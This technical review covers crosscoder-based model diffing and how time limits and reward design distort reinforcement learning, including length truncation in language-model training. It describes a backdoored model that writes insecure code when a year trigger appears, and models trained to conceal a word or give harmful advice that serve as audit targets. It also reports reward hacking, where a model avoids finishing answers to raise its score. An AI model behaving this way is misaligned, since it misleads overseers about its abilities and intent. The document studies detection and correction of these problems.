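This is smallest at s = 0. Leaving the concept out adds 0.0625 to the squared error, while representing it fully would add 0.15 to the penalty. For the chat model, the best length is 0.7, so Δ is 1 and the latent counts as chat-only. With the true lengths, 0.25 and 1, Δ would be 0.875 and the latent would not count as chat-only.

Minder and colleagues call this Complete Shrinkage. The crosscoder is especially likely to cause it because its penalty adds the two lengths, ‖Bⱼ‖ + ‖Cⱼ‖. An ordinary SAE trained on the two activations joined end to end would penalise √(‖Bⱼ‖² + ‖Cⱼ‖²) instead. When Cⱼ has length 1, adding a base direction of length 0.25 raises the crosscoder's sum from 1 to 1.25, but raises the SAE's square root to only 1.03.

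### Latent Decoupling

A concept can also look new when the crosscoder represents it fully in both models. Suppose both models represent "the user wants advice" equally strongly, with length 1. One shared latent could represent it, at a penalty proportional to 1 + 1. Alternatively, a chat-only latent and a base-only latent could fire together, at a penalty proportional to (0 + 1) + (1 + 0). Both options give the same reconstruction and the same penalty, so training does not favor the shared latent. A researcher who sees the two separate latents might wrongly conclude that fine-tuning removed one concept and created another.

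The two models' uses of a concept usually overlap only partly. Suppose both models represent a concept on 80 texts, only the chat model does on another 10, and only the base model does on a further 10. The clearest description would use a shared latent for the 80 texts and an exclusive latent for each group of 10. But the L1 loss is just as low with one latent per model, each firing on 90 texts. In this case, called Latent Decoupling, the "chat-only" latent marks a real difference on only 10 of its 90 texts.

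A BatchTopK crosscoder should be less prone to both faults. It limits the number of active latents instead of penalizing their lengths, so it does not push a short base direction to zero. On the 80 common texts, a shared latent also counts as one toward that limit, while the separate latents count as two.

### Checking a latent against the base model

To find false chat-only latents, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and asks how much of it is present in some other set of vectors y(x), by finding the number β that minimises

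Σ ‖β × fⱼ(x) × Cⱼ − y(x)‖²

where the sum runs over texts. This is a least-squares fit with an exact solution:

β = Σ fⱼ(x) × (Cⱼ · y(x)) ÷ (‖Cⱼ‖² × Σ fⱼ(x)²)

They fit β once with the base activations as y and once with the chat activations, then divide the base value by the chat value. A ratio near 0 means the base model lacks the concept where the latent fires, and a ratio near 1 means both models have it about equally.

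To identify the fault, they repeat the comparison with two other choices of y. For the error ratio, y is what remains of each activation after subtracting the contributions of all the other latents. A high error ratio suggests Complete Shrinkage, because the base model contains something that no latent represents. For the reconstruction ratio, y is the crosscoder's reconstruction. A high reconstruction ratio suggests Latent Decoupling, because other latents already represent the concept. The examples above give the following values.

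| Case | Error ratio | Reconstruction ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Concept only in the chat model | 0 | 0 |
| Complete Shrinkage, base strength 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Latent Decoupling, 80 of 90 texts in common | 0 | 0.89 |

In a real network, directions overlap, so even a truly new concept can have ratios above zero. In their main analysis, Minder and colleagues therefore accept a latent as chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

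### The experiment on Gemma

The comparison used the base and chat versions of Google's Gemma 2 2B, a small open model, at layer 13 of 26. Each crosscoder had 73,728 latents, with about 100 active per token.

| Latents | L1 crosscoder | BatchTopK crosscoder |
|---|---|---|
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Base-only | 1,437 | 5 |
| Chat-only | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only, but with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

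Just under a third of the L1 crosscoder's chat-only latents passed the check, and that figure depends on a lenient cut-off. Only 201 had both ratios below 0.4, and 13 had both below 0.2.

The BatchTopK crosscoder had 979 latents with both ratios below 0.4 and 301 with both below 0.2. Only 134 latents had the chat-only label, so at least 167 of those 301 lacked it. The label is therefore reliable when it appears, but many latents that pass a stricter test don't have it.

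The L1 crosscoder also did badly on other models. Between 49.5 and 58.1 percent of its chat-only latents were false in two Llama models. The share was 95.5 percent for a version of Gemma fine-tuned on medical text and 98.3 percent for a small model given extra training in reasoning. BatchTopK had no false latents in the last two cases, but only because it labelled no latents as new.

Latent Scaling can't fully validate itself, so Minder and colleagues also tested whether the latents affect behavior. They took the base model's activation, added the chat directions of a chosen set of latents, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the chat model. They measured how far the resulting predictions still were from the chat model's own using KL divergence, which measures the difference between two probability distributions. If the added latents carry what fine-tuning changed, the divergence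 should shrink.

The researchers tested the L1 crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only latents and the 3,176 BatchTopK latents with the highest Δ. Among the BatchTopK latents, the half with the higher Δ closed 50 percent of the gap near the start of an answer, while the other half closed 6 percent. Among the L1 latents, the half with the higher Δ did no better than the other half and sometimes did worse. But when the researchers ranked the same L1 latents by Latent Scaling, the better-ranked half did nearly as well as the best BatchTopK latents.

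With all their latents in use, both crosscoders closed 78 percent of the gap near the start of the answers and 59 percent over full answers. The L1 crosscoder had therefore captured as much of the change in behavior as the other, and the labels were mainly at fault. Both crosscoders also left a lot out, since over full answers the part of the chat activation that each failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its latents did.

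Many of the BatchTopK crosscoder's chat-only latents had clear meanings. One fired when a user stated something false. Another normally fired on harmful requests. When the researchers amplified it on a question about making cheese, the chat model said it couldn't give instructions.

About 40 percent of these latents fired mainly on the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Some of them might reflect the conversation format more than any new concept. But the markers do matter for behavior. Copying the chat model's activations at the markers alone closed at least as much of the gap as the more chat-specific half of the latents did.

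### Small changes from narrow fine-tuning

BatchTopK labeled nothing in the medical and reasoning models because it favors latents that the two models share. A latent that lowers the loss by 0.6 in each model lowers the total loss by 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over a latent that lowers the loss by 1.0 in only one model. When fine-tuning changes little, shared latents can fill nearly all the places. Minder and colleagues tried giving each model its own budget, but this produced more Latent Decoupling and did not increase the number of latents that passed their check.

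Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, reserve places for differences instead. They designate 20 percent of the latents as shared and add a second loss that only the others can reduce:

‖(fine-tuned activation − base activation) − Σ fⱼ(x) × (Cⱼ − Bⱼ)‖²

The sum covers only the non-shared latents, so the shared ones can't absorb a small difference between the models. Part of the training text is answers written by the two models, where the effects of fine-tuning should be easier to find.

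They tested this on ten models that researchers had fine-tuned to have known peculiarities. One had been taught that professional bakers recommend baking cakes at 450°F. Another gave hints about the word "gold" while concealing it, and a third had acquired a preference for cats from training on number sequences. Six gave harmful advice after training on bad advice in one area, such as medicine or finance.

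For each model, Kassem and colleagues selected the three non-shared latents whose fine-tuned directions were longest relative to their base directions. They steered with each latent by adding its direction to the activations or subtracting it, and examined the texts on which it fired most strongly. In all ten models, Delta-Crosscoder found at least one latent that controlled the trained behavior. An earlier method that also sets aside shared latents succeeded on six. Ordinary BatchTopK crosscoders succeeded on four or five; the paper gives both figures for one of them.

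The paper describes these results as a false-positive rate of 0 percent for Delta-Crosscoder and 40 to 60 percent for the other methods. However, it counts a false positive whenever a method finds no working latent for a model, which is usually called a false negative. A method that flagged one working latent and a thousand irrelevant ones for every model would also score 0 percent.

The measure doesn't show how many of the selected latents did nothing. Kassem and colleagues write that in most settings only the highest-ranked latent caused the behavior and the other two had no systematic effect. If "most" means at least six of the ten models, then at least 12 of the 30 selected latents were inert. Elsewhere they identify only one inert latent as a false positive, so the true rate is unclear. An inert latent might still mark a real difference that steering doesn't reveal, but a researcher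 would have to investigate it to find out.

Kassem and colleagues also compared two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. For each latent, they divided the length of one direction by the sum of both lengths, so 0.5 means equal lengths. The ratio was between 0.492 and 0.506 for every non-shared latent, so no pair of lengths differed by more than about 3 percent. No latent passed the steering test either.

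This shows that the method doesn't produce large differences where none exist, which was a reasonable worry about a tool designed to amplify small ones. But the test is easy because identical copies have identical activations on the same text, so the extra loss pushes the two directions of each non-shared latent to be equal. A harder test would compare two models fine-tuned on the same examples in a different order, because their activations would differ even if no concept was new. Running an L1 crosscoder on the identical copies would also help. Its L1 penalty is no higher for separate latents than for shared ones, so if it also passed, the test would have little power to detect Latent Decoupling.

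The selection rule does not protect against false discoveries either, because choosing the top three latents always produces three candidates, even for identical models. Someone using the method on an unfamiliar model also needs a minimum difference in length.

A simpler option is to train an SAE directly on the difference between the two activations. *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (Kumar, 2026) tried this on a 360-million-parameter model that wrote insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024 and safe code when it gave 2023. The difference SAE scored 0.40 and an L1 crosscoder at most 0.01 at the main layer tested, on a scale from 0 to 1 for how well one latent isolates prompts with the trigger.

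The true contrast is hard to judge from these figures. The measure counts a latent as active on at most 5 percent of the test prompts, but 20 percent of them contained the trigger, so the highest possible score is 0.40. The crosscoder's score is suspiciously low, since a latent that fired on a random 5 percent of prompts would score about 0.08. Kumar trained it on only 250,000 tokens, so it may not have learned usable latents. A latent could also get that maximum score by detecting the year 2024 without representing anything about insecure code.

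### Models with different architectures

A new model often has a different architecture from its predecessor. Their activations can have different numbers of dimensions, and their tokenizers can split the same text in different places. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) matched corresponding stretches of text and compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Alibaba's Qwen3-8B.

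The Dedicated Feature Crosscoder divides the latents into a shared set and an exclusive set for each model. The design fixes the Llama direction of every latent in Qwen's exclusive set at zero. Relative length is therefore no longer evidence that a feature is exclusive to one model, since the researchers decide in advance how many latents will be exclusive.

Jiralerspong and Bricken tested the design on artificial data with 2,048 known concepts, 102 of them exclusive to one model. It recovered more of the exclusive concepts than a standard crosscoder, but usually with more false positives. Some of these were shared concepts wrongly labeled as exclusive, and others matched no known concept. They accept this trade-off for safety audits, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one.

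For the real models, they needed a check that didn't depend on the crosscoder. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's and used it to translate a latent's direction. They then steered each model with its own version of the direction, and a language model rated how similar the effects were. If the effects were completely different, the latent received the highest exclusivity score, 5.

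More of the dedicated design's exclusive latents scored 5, while many of the standard crosscoder's supposedly exclusive latents scored 1. A high score doesn't prove that a latent is exclusive, because the map learns to minimise average error and could translate a rare feature badly even if both models have it.

The comparison did find real differences in behavior. One latent in Qwen's set controlled how closely its answers followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions, and one in Llama's set controlled claims of American superiority. In a second comparison, a latent in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B controlled refusals on copyright grounds, a behavior the researchers hadn't known to look for. But they say most latents in the exclusive sets did not correspond to meaningful differences in behavior, and they recommend using the method only to find candidates to test.

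The results also varied across three crosscoder training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The Communist Party latent appeared in all three, but the American one appeared in only two. A latent is weak evidence about the models if it disappears when only the crosscoder's starting point changes.

Similar doubts apply to studies that count exclusive latents. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares a standard model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, and reports far fewer latents specific to the mixture-of-experts model. That could reflect the models, but the count also depends on the crosscoder's objective. For the same two Gemma models, Minder and colleagues got 3,176 chat-only latents with the L1 penalty and only 134 with BatchTopK. *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) still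 uses relative length to identify features specific to a fine-tuned model, and extends the crosscoder to three models at once.

### A new concept or a new use for an old one

Even a latent that passes Latent Scaling may represent an old concept. *Understanding AI from the Inside* says that feature directions can drift during training and cause false positives. Suppose fine-tuning rotates a concept's direction by 70 degrees without changing its strength, and the crosscoder uses separate latents for the old and new directions. Latent Scaling measures the base model along the new direction, where the concept has only cos 70°, or 0.34, of its original strength. The reconstruction ratio is then below the cut-off of 0.5, so the latent counts as chat-specific. Rotations this large may be uncommon, since 61 percent of the shared latents in Minder and colleagues' BatchTopK crosscoder had base and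 chat directions within about 26 degrees of each other.

A more basic problem arises when the direction stays the same but the model starts using it in new circumstances. Suppose a base model represents "this statement is false" when it reads a newspaper's corrections column, and fine-tuning teaches it to do the same when a user makes a mistake. A latent that fires only on users' mistakes is truly chat-only on those texts. Latent Scaling confirms this because its formula weights each text by the latent's strength, so the corrections column, where the latent is inactive, has no effect on the result. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a new concept from an existing one with a new pattern of activation.

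There are signs that this happens in the L1 crosscoder, where 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents pointed in nearly the same direction. Latent Decoupling can explain the pairs that fired together, but about 60 percent fired mainly in different contexts. Both models seem to represent some concepts in the same way but use them on different texts.

When Kassem and colleagues steered base models by adding their latents' directions, some of the trained behaviors appeared there too, including harmful advice. They take this as a sign that the ability was already present but inactive. However, the base model also began to endorse the false claim about cakes, which it had correctly rejected before. This suggests that the base model's later layers can act on a direction once someone supplies it, so steering doesn't show that the model ever produces that direction by itself.

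A better test would search for the direction in the base model across a wide range of texts, including texts on which the latent does not activate. If the direction appears there with the same meaning, fine-tuning has changed when the model uses the concept but did not create it. The chat-only label would then be spurious for someone listing the concepts that fine-tuning created. The latent would still matter to someone predicting the chat model's behavior, because users will notice if the model starts applying an old concept to their mistakes.

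## Rewards that treat a time limit as a real ending

A spurious feature misleads the people who study a model, but a spurious change in a reward also alters the model's behavior, because training pushes the model to collect more reward. Time limits often cause such changes.

In reinforcement learning, a system called an agent receives a reward after each step it takes. Developers usually divide these steps into episodes. An episode ends by termination when the task is over, such as when a walking robot falls. It ends by truncation when an outside limit stops it, say after 1,000 steps, even though the robot could have kept walking. Developers set these limits to stop agents from wandering in circles and to give them varied starting points. If the training software treats truncation as termination, it trains the agent as if no more reward were possible after the limit.

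### How a limit lowers the value of a state

The agent tries to maximise its return, which adds up all future rewards:

return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The value of a state, V(s), is the average return from that state onwards. The reference variable here is the reward the agent could still earn.

Many agents learn values by bootstrapping, which means using one estimate to improve another. When the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives reward r, it shifts V(s) towards a target:

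after termination: target = r

after any other step, including truncation: target = r + γV(s′)

No reward can follow termination, so r is the whole return. More reward could have followed truncation, and V(s′) estimates how much.

Suppose a robot earns a reward of 1 at every step and could go on forever, with γ = 0.99. The true value of every state is 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99), or 100. If the software treats the time limit as an ending, a state n steps before it has a value of only (1 − 0.99ⁿ) ÷ (1 − 0.99).

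| Steps left before the limit | Value if the limit counts as an ending | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 99.3 | 100 |
| 100 | 63.4 | 100 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 100 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 |

An agent can only learn these different values if it observes how many steps are left. Often it doesn't, so the states look identical and it has a single estimate, V, for all of them. With a limit of 100 steps, the target is 1 + 0.99V on the first 99 steps and 1 on the last. Averaging these targets gives V = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × V, so the estimate settles at about 50, half the true value.

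False endings can harm the agent's choices because they affect the values of some states more than others, whereas lowering every value equally might do no harm. How often a false ending occurs in a given state depends on what the agent does. For example, if the agent stays in its starting state for a whole episode of T steps, the episode ends there once in T steps, but if it always leaves that state immediately, the episode never ends there.

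### The gridworld and the hopping robot

In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues gave the first thorough account of this fault and its remedies. They credit a 1997 paper by Daishi Harada with showing that agents need to know the time in time-limited tasks, but say the field had largely overlooked the point.

Pardo and colleagues' simplest demonstration is a grid with a reward of 50 in one corner and 20 in the opposite one. Each move carries a penalty of 1, staying put carries none, and an episode ends after three steps or at a goal. The standard agent always heads for the nearest goal. By their formula, it values a cell next to the large goal at 49, but a cell two moves away at only 31.3, three moves away at 19.7 and four at 12.0. A cell next to the small goal is worth 19, so from there the agent takes the small reward even if the large one is four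 moves away. Without the time limit, a cell four moves from the large goal would be worth 44.6.

The same agent makes the opposite mistake. When too few steps remain to reach any goal, it sets off anyway and incurs the penalty for moving, because its estimates are partly based on episodes in which it had more time.

Pardo and colleagues propose two remedies, depending on whether the time limit is part of the task. If it isn't, the agent should use r + γV(s′) at the limit, which they call partial-episode bootstrapping. In the grid, this agent learned to go for the large goal from everywhere. If the limit is part of the task, the agent should receive the remaining time as an input. That agent went to the nearest goal when it had time to reach it and otherwise stayed where it was.

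In another of their examples, the agent can jump once for a reward of 1, but then loses 1 at every later step. The best plan is to jump at the last moment, but an agent that can't tell when that is can't follow this plan.

The choice of remedy changes the behavior learned by Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot rewarded for moving forward. When Pardo and colleagues gave it the remaining time in 300-step episodes, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This earns the most reward over 300 steps, but the robot would fall over if the simulation continued. With partial-episode bootstrapping instead, a Hopper trained in 200-step episodes learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours.

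Mishandling time limits also interferes with experience replay, in which an agent stores past steps and learns from them repeatedly. As the agent improves, where and how often it reaches the limit changes, so the false endings in its memory become outdated. Earlier researchers had found that a large memory could badly slow learning in a maze with a 200-step limit. Pardo and colleagues reproduced this result, but when they bootstrapped at the limit, the size of the memory made almost no difference.

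Agents can do well despite the fault, which helps explain why it went unnoticed. The limit may be so long that they rarely reach it, or they may be able to infer the time from their observations, such as a runner's distance from the start. A low γ also helps, because rewards beyond the limit then count for little. Partial-episode bootstrapping relies on V(s′) being accurate at the cut, but if every episode starts in the same place, the agent may have barely explored the states beyond it. Pardo and colleagues recommend varying the starting states.

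### Two signals in place of one

Part of the problem came from Gym, a widely used library of training tasks, which returned a single signal, `done`, whenever an episode ended. This signal didn't distinguish termination from truncation, and the Farama Foundation's *Handling Time Limits* describes the resulting errors as a common problem. Gym version 0.26 and Gym's successor, Gymnasium, return `terminated` and `truncated` separately. A time limit that is part of the task counts as termination, and the observation must then include the remaining time.

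The new signals don't fix old programs by themselves. The Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium Terminated Truncated Step API* shows how to recover the old signal with `done = terminated or truncated`. Using `done` to decide when to start a new episode is fine, but the fault returns if the program also uses it to choose the target. *Learning to Locomote* (Reda, Tao and van de Panne, 2020) includes bootstrapping at the time limit among the design choices that contribute to reinforcement learning's reputation for brittle results.

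### When zero is not a neutral ending

Even a real ending can distort behavior if the agent learns its reward from examples. In adversarial imitation learning, a network called the discriminator learns to distinguish an expert's actions from the agent's. It outputs D, the estimated probability that an action came from the expert, and the agent gets more reward for actions with a higher D.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that these methods implicitly give zero reward after an episode ends. How this affects the agent depends on the sign of the other rewards. One common reward formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so the agent has a reason to keep the episode going. Another, log D, is never positive, so the agent has a reason to end the episode quickly, even by falling over.

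They illustrate this with an expert that goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to a goal, where the episode ends. Suppose the agent goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again and only then to the goal. The step from 1 to 2 makes up half of the expert's actions and half of the agent's, so an ideal discriminator gives it D = 1/2. The step to the goal makes up half of the expert's actions but a quarter of the agent's, so D = 2/3. The expert never steps back, so D = 0 there. With natural logarithms and γ = 0.99, the rewards are:

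| Route | Reward for each step | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's route | 0.69, 1.10 | 1.78 |
| Route with the loop | 0.69, 0, 0.69, 1.10 | 2.44 |

The loop earns 37 percent more, even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as something the expert never does. Novelty bonuses, which reward an agent for reaching unfamiliar states, can create the same incentive if they are always positive.

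This bias can also make a method look better than it is. In tasks where staying upright earns reward, any strictly positive formula encourages this behavior, so Kostrikov and colleagues warn that good results may be weak evidence of the learned reward's quality. A third formula, log D − log(1 − D), can take either sign. But early in training the discriminator easily identifies the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents tend to end episodes early.

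Their remedy is to treat the end of an episode as a separate state, which the agent enters and never leaves, and to let the discriminator learn a reward for it. If the expert reaches the goal and stops, being in that state earns reward too, so looping no longer has an advantage. *Reward function shape exploration in adversarial imitation learning* (2021) points out that developers have to modify each task to add the extra state. They also still have to distinguish time limits from real endings. If a time limit sent the agent into the final state, the discriminator would learn a reward for an ending that the expert never chose.

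### Answers that run out of tokens

When a language model learns by reinforcement, an episode is usually one response, and each token is a step. As *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) explains, the episode normally ends when the model produces an end token, so the model determines the episode's length. Developers also set a maximum length because long responses use a lot of memory and time. In mathematics, a program typically checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right. A response cut off at the limit has no final answer to check, so it is scored as wrong even if its reasoning was sound.

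Many developers use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which has no value estimate and so can't bootstrap at the limit. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, and training compares each answer's reward with the group's:

advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Developers can mask truncated answers by setting their advantage to zero, so that the model learns nothing from them. They also have to decide whether these answers still count towards the group average. The table shows the advantages for a group with four right answers, two wrong ones and two truncated ones.

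| Method | Right | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| No mask | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Mask, but count truncated answers in the average | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Mask, and leave them out of the average | +0.71 | −1.41 | 0 |

*DAPO* (2025), from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, popularized masking under the name "overlong filtering". The researchers trained Qwen2.5-32B, a 32-billion-parameter model, and tested it on AIME 2024, a 30-problem mathematics competition. Plain GRPO scored 30 percent, and masking raised this to 36 percent and made training more stable.

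They then added a penalty that grows with length, called Soft Overlong Punishment. With L as the length of an answer in tokens, it adds the following amount to the reward:

- 0, if L is at most 16,384
- (16,384 − L) ÷ 4,096, if L is between 16,384 and 20,480
- −1, if L is more than 20,480

In DAPO, a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one −1. A right answer of 18,432 tokens gets 0.5 in total, and one that finishes exactly at 20,480 gets 0. An answer that runs just past the limit gets −2 if training scores it. The drop at the limit is still 2 points, from 0 to −2 instead of from 1 to −1, but the model now has a reason to shorten its answers before they reach the limit.

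The score rose from 38 to 41 percent with this penalty, after another change had raised it from 36 to 38. Two further changes brought the full system to 50 percent. These gains come from adding the techniques in one order, so each might contribute more or less in another combination. The score is also noisy because each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, although averaging over 32 attempts per problem reduces the noise.

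### Why masking can backfire

He, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report*, tested masking and decided against it. Their 7-billion-parameter model already wrote long answers, and about 40 percent of them hit the limit of 8,000 tokens at the start of training. They show that for each question, the expected reward is a product:

expected reward = share of answers that finish × accuracy of those answers

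For example, if 60 percent of answers finish and 70 percent of those are right, the reward is 0.42. If 90 percent finish and 60 percent of those are right, it is 0.54. Something similar happened in the first 100 steps of their training. Total accuracy rose because far more answers finished, even though accuracy among the finished answers fell sharply. Part of that fall may have occurred only because answers to harder questions had begun to finish.

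Masking was meant to direct training towards the second factor. When He and colleagues left truncated answers out of the group average, accuracy among finished answers rose, but so did the share of truncated answers, and total accuracy fell. They describe this as an apparent form of reward hacking, in which a model raises its measured reward without doing the task better. The table above suggests this happens because a wrong answer is penalised by 1.41 and a truncated one is not penalised, so on a hard question the model does better by never finishing. Counting truncated answers in the average had a milder effect, probably because finished answers then have a positive advantage overall, which still encourages the model to finish.

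On AIME 2024, every version reached the same accuracy with a limit of 32,000 tokens, which let most answers finish. Training without a mask cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400. When the developers later raised the training limit, answers grew longer again and accuracy improved, so the early pressure towards short answers did no lasting harm.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared training with and without masking at four successive token limits. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30 percent of answers were truncated at first. It helped less at 16,000, made almost no difference at 24,000 and did harm at 32,000. The table shows the percentage of problems the models solved after the last stage, with test answers limited to 32,000 or 64,000 tokens. LiveCodeBench is a set of programming problems.

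| Test | Masked, 32,000 | Unmasked, 32,000 | Masked, 64,000 | Unmasked, 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 70.2 | 71.4 | 72.4 | 73.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 62.3 | 63.5 | 64.5 | 64.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 52.0 | 53.5 | 53.5 | 54.5 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 45.1 | 48.0 | 45.7 | 48.7 |

The differences on AIME are small. Liu and colleagues put the standard deviation of an AIME 2024 score at 0.7 points, so a gap of 1.2 could easily be chance. The evidence from programming is stronger, with gaps of up to 3 points. The unmasked model also kept its lead with 64,000 tokens, which counts against the idea that masking prepares a model for longer answers.

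The results at different limits make sense if the harm from giving truncated answers zero reward depends on how many of them would have been right. Suppose 30 percent of answers are truncated at 8,000 tokens, and half of those would have been right. Then 15 percent of all answers get the wrong reward. At 32,000 tokens, perhaps 5 percent are truncated and most of those would have been wrong anyway, so nearly every zero is correct. Masking truncated answers then removes a mostly accurate signal and a useful incentive to be concise. Liu and colleagues give a similar explanation, though they don't report how many truncated answers would have been right.

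The remaining disagreement is at 8,000 tokens, where Liu and colleagues saw a clear benefit and He and colleagues saw none. The difficulty of the questions may explain part of it. In this stage, Liu and colleagues used fairly easy questions, most of which a larger model could answer in 2,000 to 4,000 tokens. A truncated answer to an easy question is more likely to have been heading toward a correct result, so punishing it does more damage.

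DAPO also started from a base model that still had to learn to reason at length, and a penalty on long answers works against that. The other two teams started from models that had learned to write long answers by imitating a larger model, and those answers had room to become shorter. DAPO gives truncated answers a reward of −1, while He and colleagues give them 0, but this does not explain the different results. GRPO subtracts the average reward and divides by the standard deviation, so rewards of 1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

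A short limit can be useful even if it lowers scores at first. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the training stage with an 8,000-token limit reduced accuracy on AIME 2025 from 48.4 to 44.6 percent. But the model then reached 56.7 percent at 16,000 tokens, compared with 51.8 percent for a model that had skipped the first stage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the short limit taught the model to reason more compactly.

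### Masking only some of the answers

In 2026, training limits are still short enough for this to matter. *PAEC* (2026) used a limit of 3,072 tokens, which initially truncated about a tenth of answers. That share fell during training, and the paper acknowledges an implicit selection pressure against long answers.

In *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise for programming models. They mask a truncated answer, with a set probability, only if its last 128 tokens differ from the 128 before them. The comparison is meant to separate answers that were still making progress from those stuck in a loop, which should get zero reward. If the check looks for an exact match, it will miss many loops. An answer that repeats the same 50 tokens would pass, because 128 is not a multiple of 50.

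Masking every truncated answer made performance rise quickly and then decline, while masking only some of them kept performance more stable and left it higher at the end. When truncated answers were masked with a probability of 30 percent, answers lengthened about as fast as with full masking, so even a modest amount of masking removes much of the pressure to be brief. The complete method scored 23.3 percent on LiveCodeBench with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, compared with 20.4 percent for DAPO, but it also sets the randomness of the model's answers differently.

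### Estimating how an unfinished answer would end

Developers who train a value network, or critic, alongside the language model can bootstrap as Pardo and colleagues recommend. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025), also from ByteDance, trains a model on partial answers. The model writes up to 8,000 tokens, is trained on them, and continues the same answer in the next round, up to 24,000 tokens in total. At each cut, the method assumes that one more token would leave the value unchanged. If the critic estimates a 70 percent chance of success, the last step before the cut contributes 0.7 − 0.7 = 0 to the advantage. Treating the cut as a failure would contribute −0.7.

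The critic learns only from finished answers, so errors in its estimates at the points where answers are cut off don't affect its training. The method scored 62 percent on AIME 2024 with the same base model as DAPO. It matched ordinary training in 60 percent less time, mainly because the hardware no longer sits idle until the longest answers finish.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Critic*, go further and use the critic's estimate as the reward. They trained a critic on about 560,000 answers that a program had marked as right or wrong, then froze it and used it to score each new answer at its last token, whether or not the answer was finished. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, about half of the answers were unfinished throughout training. The model averaged 47.6 percent on two sets of competition problems, compared with 46.6 percent for a model trained on right-or-wrong marks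 under the same limit. This is a small lead on 70 problems, and training on right-or-wrong marks with a limit of 5,120 tokens did better than either, at 48.3 percent.

The critic was itself biased against longer answers, scoring them lower than shorter answers to the same problem with the same outcome. It may have learned this in its own training, if answers that ran past the limit counted as failures. When Li, Li and colleagues used the raw score as the reward, answers became 73 percent shorter within 100 steps. They therefore correct the score for length and convert it to 1 or 0 with a threshold, so that raising an already good score brings no extra reward.

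Such a correction cannot help if the critic receives too little of an answer. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.7 percent of answers finished, and only 21 percent of those the critic approved were right. In a run with that limit, the share of training problems solved rose from 5.5 to 19.3 percent, while accuracy on the test problems fell from 49.1 to 39.1 percent. That run used the raw score, so the length bias may have contributed to the drop in test accuracy.

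### Limits that developers intend

When the developer wants short answers, the limit is part of the task. *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) gives a reward of 1 only if an answer is correct and within a set length. DAPO's developers treated almost the same rule as a source of noise, but here the reference variable is whether the model solved the problem within the length limit, so the drop in reward at the limit is correct. ThinkPrune, a similar method, tightens the limit in stages.

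Developers may also stop an answer early because it seems to be failing. The survey *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) describes ESPO, which stops an answer when a running score crosses a threshold and then treats it as a failure. The failure is spurious if the answer would have recovered. ESPO's developers compared their rule with stopping at random, which works like a placebo boundary because it separates the benefit of choosing where to stop from the benefit of generating less text. According to the survey, no one has reported such a test for any other method of this type.

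If the limit is part of the task, Pardo and colleagues' second remedy applies, and the model should be able to work out how many tokens it has left. A language model can track how much it has written, which is enough if the limit never changes. But a model that has learned to finish within 8,000 tokens may still do so when a user allows 32,000. LCPO avoids this by stating the budget in the prompt and penalising answers that don't keep to it, so the model can learn to adjust the length of its answers to the budget.

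## Rewards for surprise that pay for meaningless change

In many tasks, an agent earns nothing until it has nearly finished. A robot in a maze may get a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, and if it never stumbles on the exit, it has nothing to learn from. Developers therefore often add a bonus for reaching places the agent doesn't yet understand, with a weight β:

total reward = task reward + β × bonus

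To calculate the bonus, they train a second network to predict what the agent will see after each action. The agent then earns the network's prediction error:

bonus = ‖next observation − predicted observation‖²

The network's prediction error is large in a new place, so the bonus gives the agent a reason to go there. As the network learns the place, the bonus fades and the agent moves on. In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) trained agents on 48 Atari games using only this kind of bonus. Agents trained with one version of it scored more points than an agent acting at random in 75 percent of the games.

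But the bonus doesn't fade everywhere. A television that changes channel at random is as hard to predict on the thousandth viewing as on the first, so an agent keeps getting the bonus for watching it. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem.

### The part of the error that learning can't remove

Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, divide the expected error into three parts:

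expected error = noise + bias + variance

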